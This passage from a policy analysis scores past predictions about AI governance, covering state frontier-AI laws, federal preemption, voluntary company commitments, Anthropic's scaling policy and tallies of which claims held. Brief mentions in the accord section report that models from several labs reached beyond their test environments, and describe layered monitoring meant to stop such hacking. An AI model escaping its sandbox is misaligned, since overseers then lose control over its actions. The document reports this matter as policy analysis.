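| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No | No | From 2028 |
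| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The set of models covered changed much less than the duties. According to CSIS, Epoch AI's public estimates put only three models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true number is probably higher, because companies seldom publish the figure. Newsom had objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but SB 53 does the same, and a clause requiring the attorney general to propose ways to deal with smaller developers was dropped. That suggests the burden on developers mattered more to whether the bill became law than the objection about size.

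### Illinois and the outside audit

On 3 September 2026, five legislators from three states, including Illinois, called on the AI companies to agree on a jointly negotiated and independently verified plan for pacing their work (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*).

The Illinois House passed SB 315 on 27 May by 110 votes to 0, and the bill became law over the summer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that it closely follows the California and New York laws but adds the yearly independent audit that advocates had failed to get in those states. Auditors must meet competence standards, declare conflicts of interest and publish reports. Large developers must also run an anonymous channel for employees' concerns and send monthly updates to each person who reports one.

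The law is less strict than its audit requirement suggests. Amendments, some requested by Anthropic, moved the main deadline from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that the law creates no civil liability, according to Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. One observer quoted there said lawmakers had chosen what was "politically achievable" and called the result a low baseline. The Daily Herald reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. OpenAI endorsed the shared state template as the basis of a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

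OpenAI may not support audit requirements in every state. According to Axios, Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, said in September that the company had tried to weaken or defeat audit proposals in states including Massachusetts. The Massachusetts bill that CSIS examined would require developers only to disclose whether they used an outside auditor.

The sponsors doubt that laws like theirs are enough. In their statement, they call coordinated pacing by the companies "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe, and they say AI will probably advance faster than governments can act.

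### Whether a weaker law refutes the pessimists

SB 53 would have disproved a claim made in October 2024 that California would never regulate frontier AI. A narrower claim, that no state would enact the strongest parts of SB 1047, would have held so far for the release ban, the shutdown requirement and the duties on compute providers, but not for the audit requirement.

People also disagree about which part of SB 1047 was the strongest. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mainly required a developer who spends $100 million on a model to "create, publish and abide by" safety protocols of its own choosing. By that description, SB 53 enacted most of SB 1047. But SB 1047's release ban would have held every company to a standard it had not written itself. Under SB 53, a company could follow a lax framework and still release a model that SB 1047 would have kept off the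 market.

A fair assessment applies the same standard to the pessimists and to Wiener. If SB 53 is enough to prove the pessimists wrong, then Wiener did get the job done, but his prediction has mostly failed if the job was to pass SB 1047's safeguards.

The forum post's claim about mimicry needs the same care because it makes an exception for the same people and organisations. SB 53 falls under that exception because Wiener wrote it and two of the three groups that sponsored SB 1047 also sponsored it. New York and Illinois are harder to classify. Different legislators wrote their laws, although CSIS found that many of the same organisations had been involved in the various state bills. These states also copied mostly from SB 53. The claim therefore failed in part, because SB 1047's successor became a model for other states even though SB 1047 itself did not.

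The author's reason has held up less well than the claim, because the AI safety movement did become an organised interest group. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $72.3 million of spending by AI-focused political committees in the 2026 elections. Committees backed by investors and technology executives spent $27.9 million, and those that wanted tighter rules spent $44.4 million.

Three states have passed laws on frontier models, which disproves the claim that industry money would block any bill. The California Assembly's September 2025 analysis of SB 53 lists two industry groups as opposed and three more as opposed unless it was amended further. Nobody has yet disproved the narrower claim that a state cannot enact a strong frontier law if all the leading developers fight it. In each of the three states, lawmakers passed a bill only after softening it, and at least one leading developer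 backed the laws in California and Illinois.

| Claim about the states | Speaker and date | What it concerns | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legislature is highly unlikely to override the veto | Linklaters, autumn 2024 | Adoption | Held |
| There might not be another try | *SB 1047 gets vetoed*, autumn 2024 | Adoption | Too hedged to score |
| Nobody else will copy the bill | *SB 1047 gets vetoed*, autumn 2024 | Adoption | Failed in part |
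| Industry money will block any frontier bill | No single speaker | Adoption | Failed |
| No state will enact SB 1047's strongest duties | No single speaker | Adoption | Held, except for audits |
| "We are going to get the job done" | Wiener, September 2024 | Adoption (comparison group) | Held for a weaker law |

### Whether Washington could sweep the state laws away

Some people expected states to pass AI laws and the federal government to override them. This was a reasonable expectation in the spring of 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove that provision. California and New York enacted their frontier AI laws within the next six months.

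President Trump tried another approach in December 2025, signing an executive order against "onerous" state AI laws. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court, outlined limits on federal funding for states that kept them, and asked Congress for a uniform national law. The following May, The Center Square's *Illinois AI regulations have mild industry support, could draw federal ire* (2026) warned that new AI laws might bring Illinois more federal scrutiny. Three weeks later, the Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously.

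An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law. Only Congress or a court can override state law. In November 2026 the privacy group EPIC turned this into an impossibility claim, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). EPIC is hardly neutral, since it has contested every federal attempt at preemption since the order, but its legal point is strong. The remaining danger to the states is that the task force wins in court. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes a lawsuit over Colorado's AI law as the test case. That law targets discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so a ruling on it might not settle much about frontier models.

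Congress could still override state AI laws, which the president cannot do. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would have overridden those laws for three years (Kelley (2026), *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). One safety group thought it did too little about "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call (2026), *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Obernolte and Trahan then turned the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which would override fewer state rules and add auditing requirements. The bill had not passed by early December.

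Preemption plans have therefore shrunk since 2025, and the prediction that the federal government would override the state laws has been wrong so far. A milder version of that prediction might still come true with the states' consent, because all three laws let developers comply by following a designated federal standard that is substantially equivalent. Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's own.

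### Congress and the superintelligence ban

The claim that Congress would pass no comprehensive AI law has held. Wiener complained of Congress's "continuing paralysis" in 2024, and two years later Addicting Info reported that there was still no such law. The pending chip bills are too narrow to count as one. The administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. In spring 2026, after Anthropic restricted access to a model that could find thousands of software flaws on its own, the administration briefly considered reviewing the most capable models before release, but its June order only invited companies to take part. In September it reached a voluntary accord with leading companies.

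Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. Its definition of superintelligence includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. That definition could cover models already on sale, given that OpenAI's leaders were talking about the arrival of human-level AI when they released Astra that month.

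Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill "faces long odds" in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. The bill has not become law, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it lapses, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, though in a very different Congress.

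### Forecasts after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) gives them at least 256 of the 435 House seats and 55 of the 100 Senate seats. The law firm predicts hearings, subpoenas and a "dramatic uptick" in state and federal bills, with AI at the top of the new Congress's agenda.

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, written the morning after the election, Hashim (2026) suspects that Congress will pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. Supporters could plausibly find the votes to pass it. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so four or five Republicans would have to join the Democrats. The president's signature would be harder to get. Overriding a veto takes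 67 senators and 290 representatives, so supporters would need about 12 Republicans in the Senate and more than 30 in the House. Hashim thinks the scale of the defeat could lead Trump to sign, but admits that Trump is unpredictable.

The Democrats may also disagree among themselves. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) predicted two days later in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that pressure to deliver would probably split the party, because voters had elected many different kinds of Democrats without much consensus on AI. Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that her colleagues cannot wait for the 2028 presidential election. Leicht gave similar advice around the start of 2026 in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, when he expected one last push for preemption and then a window for legislation between the midterms and the next primaries.

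It is hard to say how strong a mandate the election gave them. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but Hashim doubts that AI decided many races outside local contests and ballot measures. Gage also reports that all 11 candidates targeted by two groups critical of the AI industry lost, though some would probably have lost anyway in such a lopsided year.

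| Claim about Washington | Speaker and date | What it concerns | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress will pass no comprehensive AI law | No single speaker | Adoption | Held so far |
| The superintelligence ban faces long odds | Cappelletti, September 2026 | Adoption | Held so far |
| Washington will sweep away the state laws | No single speaker | Adoption (comparison group) | Failed so far |
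| No president or agency can erase state AI laws | EPIC, November 2026 | Adoption | Still open |
| A bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act will pass in early 2027 | Hashim, November 2026 | Adoption (comparison group) | Still open |
| Pressure will probably make Democrats fracture over AI | Irwin and colleagues, November 2026 | Adoption | Still open |

California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress begins.

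## Voluntary commitments by AI companies

AI companies published safety frameworks well before California, New York and Illinois required them, which counts against the pessimistic claim that competitors would never bind themselves. Other pessimists expected companies to promise freely and then drop any commitments that became expensive.

Judging that second view requires looking at durability as well as adoption and compliance. A promise is durable if it is still in force when the situation it was made for arises. Because a company writes its own voluntary commitments, it can keep a promise for two years and then delete it without breaking any rule.

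### What people predicted

It is hard to find a named person who said outright that AI companies would never make safety commitments. The nearest dated claim is about slowing development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, from February 2026, reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested it was impossible for any one company to slow development without regulators. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training that summer without a regulator's order. Because the wording is Semafor's, the failed claim shouldn't be attributed to the two executives.

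Paul Christiano, who helped invent safety frameworks, made a more modest forecast in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He thought voluntary commitments were unlikely to be universal and could not replace regulation. He also thought a framework like Anthropic's made a pause more likely if safeguards fell behind.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, former OpenAI board members who voted to remove Sam Altman in 2023, made the clearest claim that promises would not last. They wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

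Eliezer Yudkowsky may have made a stronger claim, but nobody has established when. After Anthropic weakened its framework in 2026, he wrote that he had never had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in it. In the discussion that followed, one reader wanted evidence from before the change, citing hindsight bias and fallible memory. Another replied that the recollections of two or three people who had heard him would count for a lot. Those recollections would be strong evidence, but scoring the claim would still require its date and wording.

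### Who signed, and who was late

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. They promised to test their own models for dangers by attacking them, share information about risks, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to major social problems. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024, but Elon Musk's xAI did not sign.

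The July text applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so a company could sign without changing any product. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best model.

Sixteen companies made a more demanding promise at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The group included xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba, and four more companies signed later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below thresholds it had set itself.

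Anthropic had published the first such framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Williams and Freund counted twelve companies with frameworks by early 2026 in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI. By that count, at least eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had not published one a year after the deadline. xAI had only a draft for the Paris summit and took until August 2025 to finish it.

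### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon, which were among the first to sign voluntary commitments in 2023, attended the White House lunch but did not sign the accord. Mark Zuckerberg had the idea for the accord after sitting next to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, and he circulated the draft himself.

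Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
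4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that somebody acts on them.

The point about hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had reached beyond test environments. Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding.

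The original text had no penalties or dates. On 3 December, the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists these dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
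| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring in minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

A company could meet all three December deadlines by naming a team, signing a contract and publishing a timetable. Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting. Still, Illinois will not require outside audits until 2028, so companies that keep to these dates will have auditors at least a year before any state requires them.

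### How well companies kept the 2023 promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check on those commitments. It breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. It scores 16 companies on each indicator, using evidence from the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024.

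The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments better suited what the early signatories were already doing.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, got zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government. Companies scored best on marking AI-generated content, partly because those that make no sound or image models passed automatically.

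These numbers measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company got a zero if the researchers found no public evidence, but only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security. Scoring also took judgement. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people ticking boxes at random at the same overall rate would have agreed on about half.

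An earlier check relied on the companies' own answers. In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found more progress on watermarks and on attacking models to find flaws than on sharing information and public reporting.

The leading developers, at least, carried out some of their commitments, contrary to the cynical view that companies would sign and then do nothing. But no company could show that it had met every commitment, and it is impossible to tell from either study how much the companies would have done anyway. For example, all sixteen publish what their models can do, but they also have a commercial reason to, because it advertises the models.

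Wang and colleagues blame much of this on the design, since the White House created no way to monitor the promises. They recommend precise commitments that target the right companies and that outsiders can verify. The 2026 accord is more precise and better targeted, because it includes dates and applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models. Its verification is weaker than it looks, since the outside auditors report to a committee of the company's own board.

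### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic put its model Claude 2 at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk that someone causes a catastrophe, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

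Anthropic would test for such abilities whenever the effective compute behind a model grew fourfold, and at least every three months. It set the warning thresholds low, aiming for a sixfold safety margin. If a model crossed a threshold before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the danger was real, it would not resume training until those safeguards were ready. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so.

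Anthropic could change the policy with its board's approval, and it reserved the right to loosen the limits in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened catastrophe. In October 2024 it greatly widened that exception. According to Williams and Freund, a footnote now let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

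Anthropic also weakened other parts of the policy shortly before they would have mattered. In 2023 it promised to define its tests for level 4 before it trained a level 3 model. It dropped that promise in March 2025 as needless complexity, but added some new thresholds, according to the list of changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its level 3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that so few employees could manage it that the overall risk barely changed. It activated its level 3 safeguards the same month.

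Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on 24 February 2026, giving three reasons (Anthropic, 2026). First, its tests could no longer show that a model was safe, but they could not show that it was dangerous either, so Anthropic had only a weak case for asking others to stop. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards needed for more capable models might be impossible for one company alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Its underlying worry was that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

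Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the security those thresholds required ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, and did not think Anthropic should pause alone. He added that the old policy put pressure on the people assessing the risk, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would have such serious consequences. He was not a neutral judge, since he works for Anthropic and, as he disclosed in *We're Not Ready* (2023), was married to its president.

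Anthropic kept its existing level 3 safeguards. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if all its leading competitors can make a strong case that their models are safe and Anthropic cannot yet match them. It now also publishes a list of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4.

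Many people felt cheated. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another argued that nobody has committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding, but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what or who had relied on it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that some close observers now considered every laboratory's safety promises worthless.

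Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, particularly because the published goals and risk reports make Anthropic more open. They were less troubled than others by the loss of the pause commitment, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, but still worried that other companies would follow Anthropic in weakening their commitments without adding the extra reporting.

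Critics raised the issue again as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the dropped commitment, according to The Next Web. Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark signed the statement, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

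### Whether the promise changed anything while it lasted

The best defence of the old policy is that it got work done, even though it did not last. Karnofsky says Anthropic's models resist misuse for chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without the policy. Filters that block such requests annoy customers when they also block harmless ones, and they need work from many teams with other priorities. Those teams cooperated because there was a written standard and an officer responsible for meeting it. Karnofsky's account is more believable because he also lists disappointments. Staff disagreed about what level 3 security was meant to stop, and he worries that the focus on protecting weights drew effort away from duller security work.

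OpenAI paused training in the summer of 2026 partly because of its framework and partly because of the break-in at Hugging Face.

The best-known case of a company withholding a model gives less support to the defence of voluntary commitments. Anthropic limited Mythos, which can find software flaws on its own, to a small group of trusted partners, then added another 150 organisations in June (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic showed this restraint despite having rivals, but it had removed references to cyber operations from its policy in February, so the policy probably did not require it. Similarly, when Anthropic paused some training that summer, it had already withdrawn its general promise to do so. Both decisions suggest that fear of a particular disaster, or of being blamed for one, can restrain a company without any written promise.

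The frameworks have been useful in a limited way. They have made companies build safeguards that did not threaten their competitive position. There is no known case so far of a framework making a company give up a lead to a rival for long, which is what commitments to pause were meant to do.

### Scoring adoption, compliance and durability

| Claim | Speaker and date | What it concerns | Verdict, December 2026 |
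|---|---|---|---|
| Competing companies will never make safety commitments | No single speaker | Adoption | Failed |
| Voluntary commitments are unlikely to be universal | Christiano, October 2023 | Adoption | Held |
| No company can slow down without regulators | Semafor's summary, February 2026 | Adoption | Failed in part |
| Companies will ignore what they sign | No single speaker | Compliance | Failed in part |
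| Self-governance cannot reliably withstand profit incentives | Toner and McCauley, May 2024 | Durability | Held |
| Anthropic will pause if its safeguards fall behind | Anthropic, September 2023 | Durability (comparison group) | Failed |
| Six companies will carry out the White House accord | The signatories, September 2026 | Compliance (comparison group) | Still open |

Toner and McCauley get credit partly because they wrote "reliably", and one prominent retreat is enough to show that promises can't be relied on, even if they usually last. Anthropic also gave competition as a main reason for its retreat, which is the mechanism Toner and McCauley had described. Anthropic's promise to pause counts as failed because the company withdrew it after 29 months, before anyone could see whether it would have paused.

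In January, outsiders will be able to check whether each company has named an auditor under the accord. It will take much longer to find out whether the audits change how anyone trains a model, and that may depend on whether the companies publish the results.

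## The claims taken together, compared with predictions of success

The cases so far contain 51 impossibility claims about pauses, treaties, chip controls, laws and company promises. By December 2026, events had settled 30 of them at least in part. Sixteen had held, nine had failed and five had partly failed. The other 21 were still open, untested or too hedged to score.

The table lists the 30 settled claims. Where a claim said no one would adopt a measure, the table also marks the measure as weak or strong. A strong measure would have made a company or government give up a model, a weapon or a sale that it wanted. For sweeping claims such as "China will not restrain its AI industry", the label describes the mildest measure that would prove the claim wrong. Many speakers named no obstacle, and for their claims the obstacle column gives the most likely one.

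| Speaker and date | Claim | Obstacle | What it denied | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No single speaker | China and the US will hold no talks on AI risk | Rivalry | Adoption (weak) | Failed |
| No single speaker | They will make no shared commitment | Rivalry | Adoption (weak) | Failed |
| No single speaker | China will not restrain its AI industry | Rivalry | Adoption (weak) | Failed |
| No single speaker | States cannot agree on a definition of autonomous weapons | Technical | Adoption (weak) | Failed |
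| No single speaker | Allies will not join the chip controls | Political | Adoption (strong) | Failed |
| No single speaker | Smuggling and renting will make the controls meaningless | Technical | Effect | Failed so far |
| Table.Media, November 2023 | No EU majority for rules on foundation models | Political | Adoption (weak) | Failed |
| No single speaker | Industry money will block any state frontier bill | Political | Adoption (weak) | Failed |
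| No single speaker | Competing companies will never make safety commitments | Rivalry | Adoption (weak) | Failed |
| Gao, July 2026 | No individual actor is willing to stop alone | Rivalry | Adoption (strong) | Failed in part |
| Semafor's summary, February 2026 | No company can slow down without regulators | Rivalry | Adoption (strong) | Failed in part |
| *SB 1047 gets vetoed*, autumn 2024 | Nobody else will copy the bill | Political | Adoption (weak) | Failed in part |
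| No single speaker | Nobody can verify limits on AI at all | Technical | Compliance | Failed in part |
| No single speaker | Companies will ignore what they sign | Rivalry | Compliance | Failed in part |
| Meyer, March 2023 | No moratorium is coming soon | Political | Adoption (strong) | Held |
| Gasser, April 2023 | Nobody can bring in the pause letter's rules within six months | Political | Adoption (strong) | Held |
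| Gasser, April 2023 | Nobody can enforce a global moratorium | Political | Compliance | Held, but nobody tried |
| No single speaker | China and the US will accept no binding, verified limit | Rivalry | Adoption (strong) | Held |
| No single speaker | China will not legally limit frontier training | Rivalry | Adoption (strong) | Held |
| Anderson and Waxman, December 2012 | Limits on autonomous weapons will have little traction with the states that matter most | Political | Adoption (strong) | Held so far |
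| Crootof, 2015 | A successful ban on them is unlikely | Political | Adoption (strong) | Held so far |
| No single speaker | No binding treaty on them by the end of 2026 | Political | Adoption (strong) | Held |
| Schreinemacher, November 2022 | The Netherlands will not copy the American chip rules one for one | Political | Adoption (strong) | Held |
| CNAS, October 2023 | Smugglers can move thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year | Technical | Compliance | Held, and probably too low |
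| Linklaters, autumn 2024 | An override of the SB 1047 veto is highly unlikely | Political | Adoption (strong) | Held |
| No single speaker | No state will enact SB 1047's strongest duties | Political | Adoption (strong) | Held, except for audits |
| No single speaker | Congress will pass no comprehensive AI law | Political | Adoption (weak) | Held so far |
| Cappelletti, September 2026 | The superintelligence ban faces long odds | Political | Adoption (strong) | Held so far |
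| Christiano, October 2023 | Voluntary commitments are unlikely to be universal | Rivalry | Adoption (weak) | Held |
| Toner and McCauley, May 2024 | Self-governance cannot reliably withstand profit incentives | Rivalry | Durability | Held |

### Which patterns survive

| What the claim denied | Failed | Failed in part | Held | Not settled | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 8 | 3 | 13 | 8 | 32 |
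| Compliance | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Effect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Durability | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 9 | 5 | 16 | 21 | 51 |

A quarter of the claims about adoption failed outright, compared with one of the six claims about effect. These counts are too small to show that adoption claims fail more often, as one might expect given that a signature can refute them overnight. One more failed effect claim would reverse the order. The difference is clearer in the share of claims that events settled either way, which was three quarters for adoption and one sixth for effect.

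The strength of the measure made a much bigger difference. Seven of the ten settled claims that ruled out a weak measure failed outright, compared with one of the fourteen that ruled out a strong measure. That one was the claim that allies would stay out of the chip controls.

That gap shrinks if every doubtful case is decided the other way. The two claims about companies stopping alone would then count as full failures, as would the one about SB 1047's strongest duties, since Illinois adopted the audits. Four developments would count as too slight to refute any claim: the agreed definition of autonomous weapons, the commitments by China and the United States, safety frameworks that companies can rewrite, and other states' copying of California's weaker law. Claims against weak measures would still have failed more often, four times in ten compared with four in fourteen for claims against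 strong ones, but a difference that small could easily be luck.

Of the 15 claims that rested on a political obstacle, 11 held, compared with 5 of the other 15. This difference depends heavily on the guesses in the obstacle column, and reclassifying three or four claims would shrink it a lot. Events have not settled any claim that rested mainly on a legal obstacle.

### Who made the claims that failed

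Eight of the nine claims that failed outright have no named speaker. They are blunt versions of things that people imply or assume, and several are paired with a narrower version that held. For example, "China will not restrain its AI industry" failed, while "China will not legally limit frontier training" held. Writing claims in pairs like this tends to produce a pattern in which weak measures pass and strong ones don't, so part of the pattern comes from how the claims were worded.

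Claims with a named speaker give a fairer test, but there are only 15 of them. Eleven held, three failed in part, and one, Table.Media's forecast about the EU, failed outright. Among the named claims about adoption, nine ruled out a strong measure, and none of those failed outright. Only three ruled out a weak measure. One of these held, one failed in part and one failed outright, but three claims are too few to show a pattern.

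Wording better separates the named claims that held from those that didn't. Eight were hedged or qualified, with phrases such as "unlikely", "long odds" or "cannot reliably", and all eight held. The other seven were flat statements, and three of them held, counting Gasser's claim about enforcement, which hasn't been tested. If each hedged claim had carried a 20% chance of being wrong, all eight would still have held about one time in six, so their record doesn't prove that the speakers were too cautious. The record of the flat claims is harder to excuse, because a claim that something "won't" happen or is "impossible" should almost never be wrong, even in part.

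### Predictions that governance would succeed

An optimist could have done badly by predicting that three prominent proposals would succeed. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Later that month he and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested an international body for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

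Neither of the other two bodies existed by December 2026. The organisation that China launched that July is meant to share AI, not to inspect it. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements in September 2026, more than three years after Altman's testimony. The count excludes all three because they were proposals rather than predictions, although a forecast that they would be adopted by now would have been wrong.

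Predictions of success are rarer than proposals. GZERO Media's *The world of AI in 2024* listed "Congress does something" among its expectations for the year. In May 2024, a bipartisan group of senators published a 20-page roadmap after meeting more than 170 technology leaders, academics and others. Fortune (2024) wrote that the roadmap "punted on AI regulation". GZERO Media's review of the year, *2024*, described Congress as deadlocked while the states made progress.

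The opposite forecast had more success. After Trump's order against state AI laws, the Carnegie analyst Singer expected Congress to stay gridlocked and the states to remain central to American AI policy in 2026 (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025). Illinois then passed its frontier AI law with no votes against it in the state House.

Other predictions come from organisations that grade their own forecasts. The German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank, predicted that the US and EU would move forward on AI guardrails in 2023. Its *Transatlantic Technology Policy Pipeline 2024* called this prediction largely correct. The State of AI Report, the annual survey behind *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), publishes about ten forecasts a year and a verdict on each. Three of its past forecasts were that AI companies would face new constraints.

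| Prediction of success | Speaker and date | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The US and EU will move forward on AI guardrails | German Marshall Fund, for 2023 | Held |
| An elected US, UK or EU politician will back regulating AI labs like biosafety labs | State of AI Report, 2022 | Failed |
| US or UK competition authorities will investigate Microsoft's deal with OpenAI | State of AI Report, 2023 | Held |
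| Anthropic will pause if its safeguards fall behind | Anthropic, September 2023 | Failed |
| "We'll find a way" to pass the AI Act | Tudorache, November 2023 | Held |
| Congress will do something about AI | GZERO Media, for 2024 | Failed |
| Leading labs will change how they collect data as lawsuits reach trial | State of AI Report, 2024 | Held |
| "We are going to get the job done" | Wiener, September 2024 | Held for a weaker law |
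| There will be no pause in applying the AI Act | European Commission, July 2025 | Failed |
| Washington will sweep away the state laws | No single speaker | Failed so far |
| States will remain at the heart of US AI policy in 2026 | Singer, December 2025 | Held |

Five of these eleven predictions of success failed, or 45%. Of the impossibility claims, 30% failed outright, and 47% failed at least partly. Among statements by named speakers, four of ten predictions of success failed outright, compared with one of fifteen impossibility claims. This comparison favours the pessimists, though many of them had the easier task of saying that something drastic would not happen soon.

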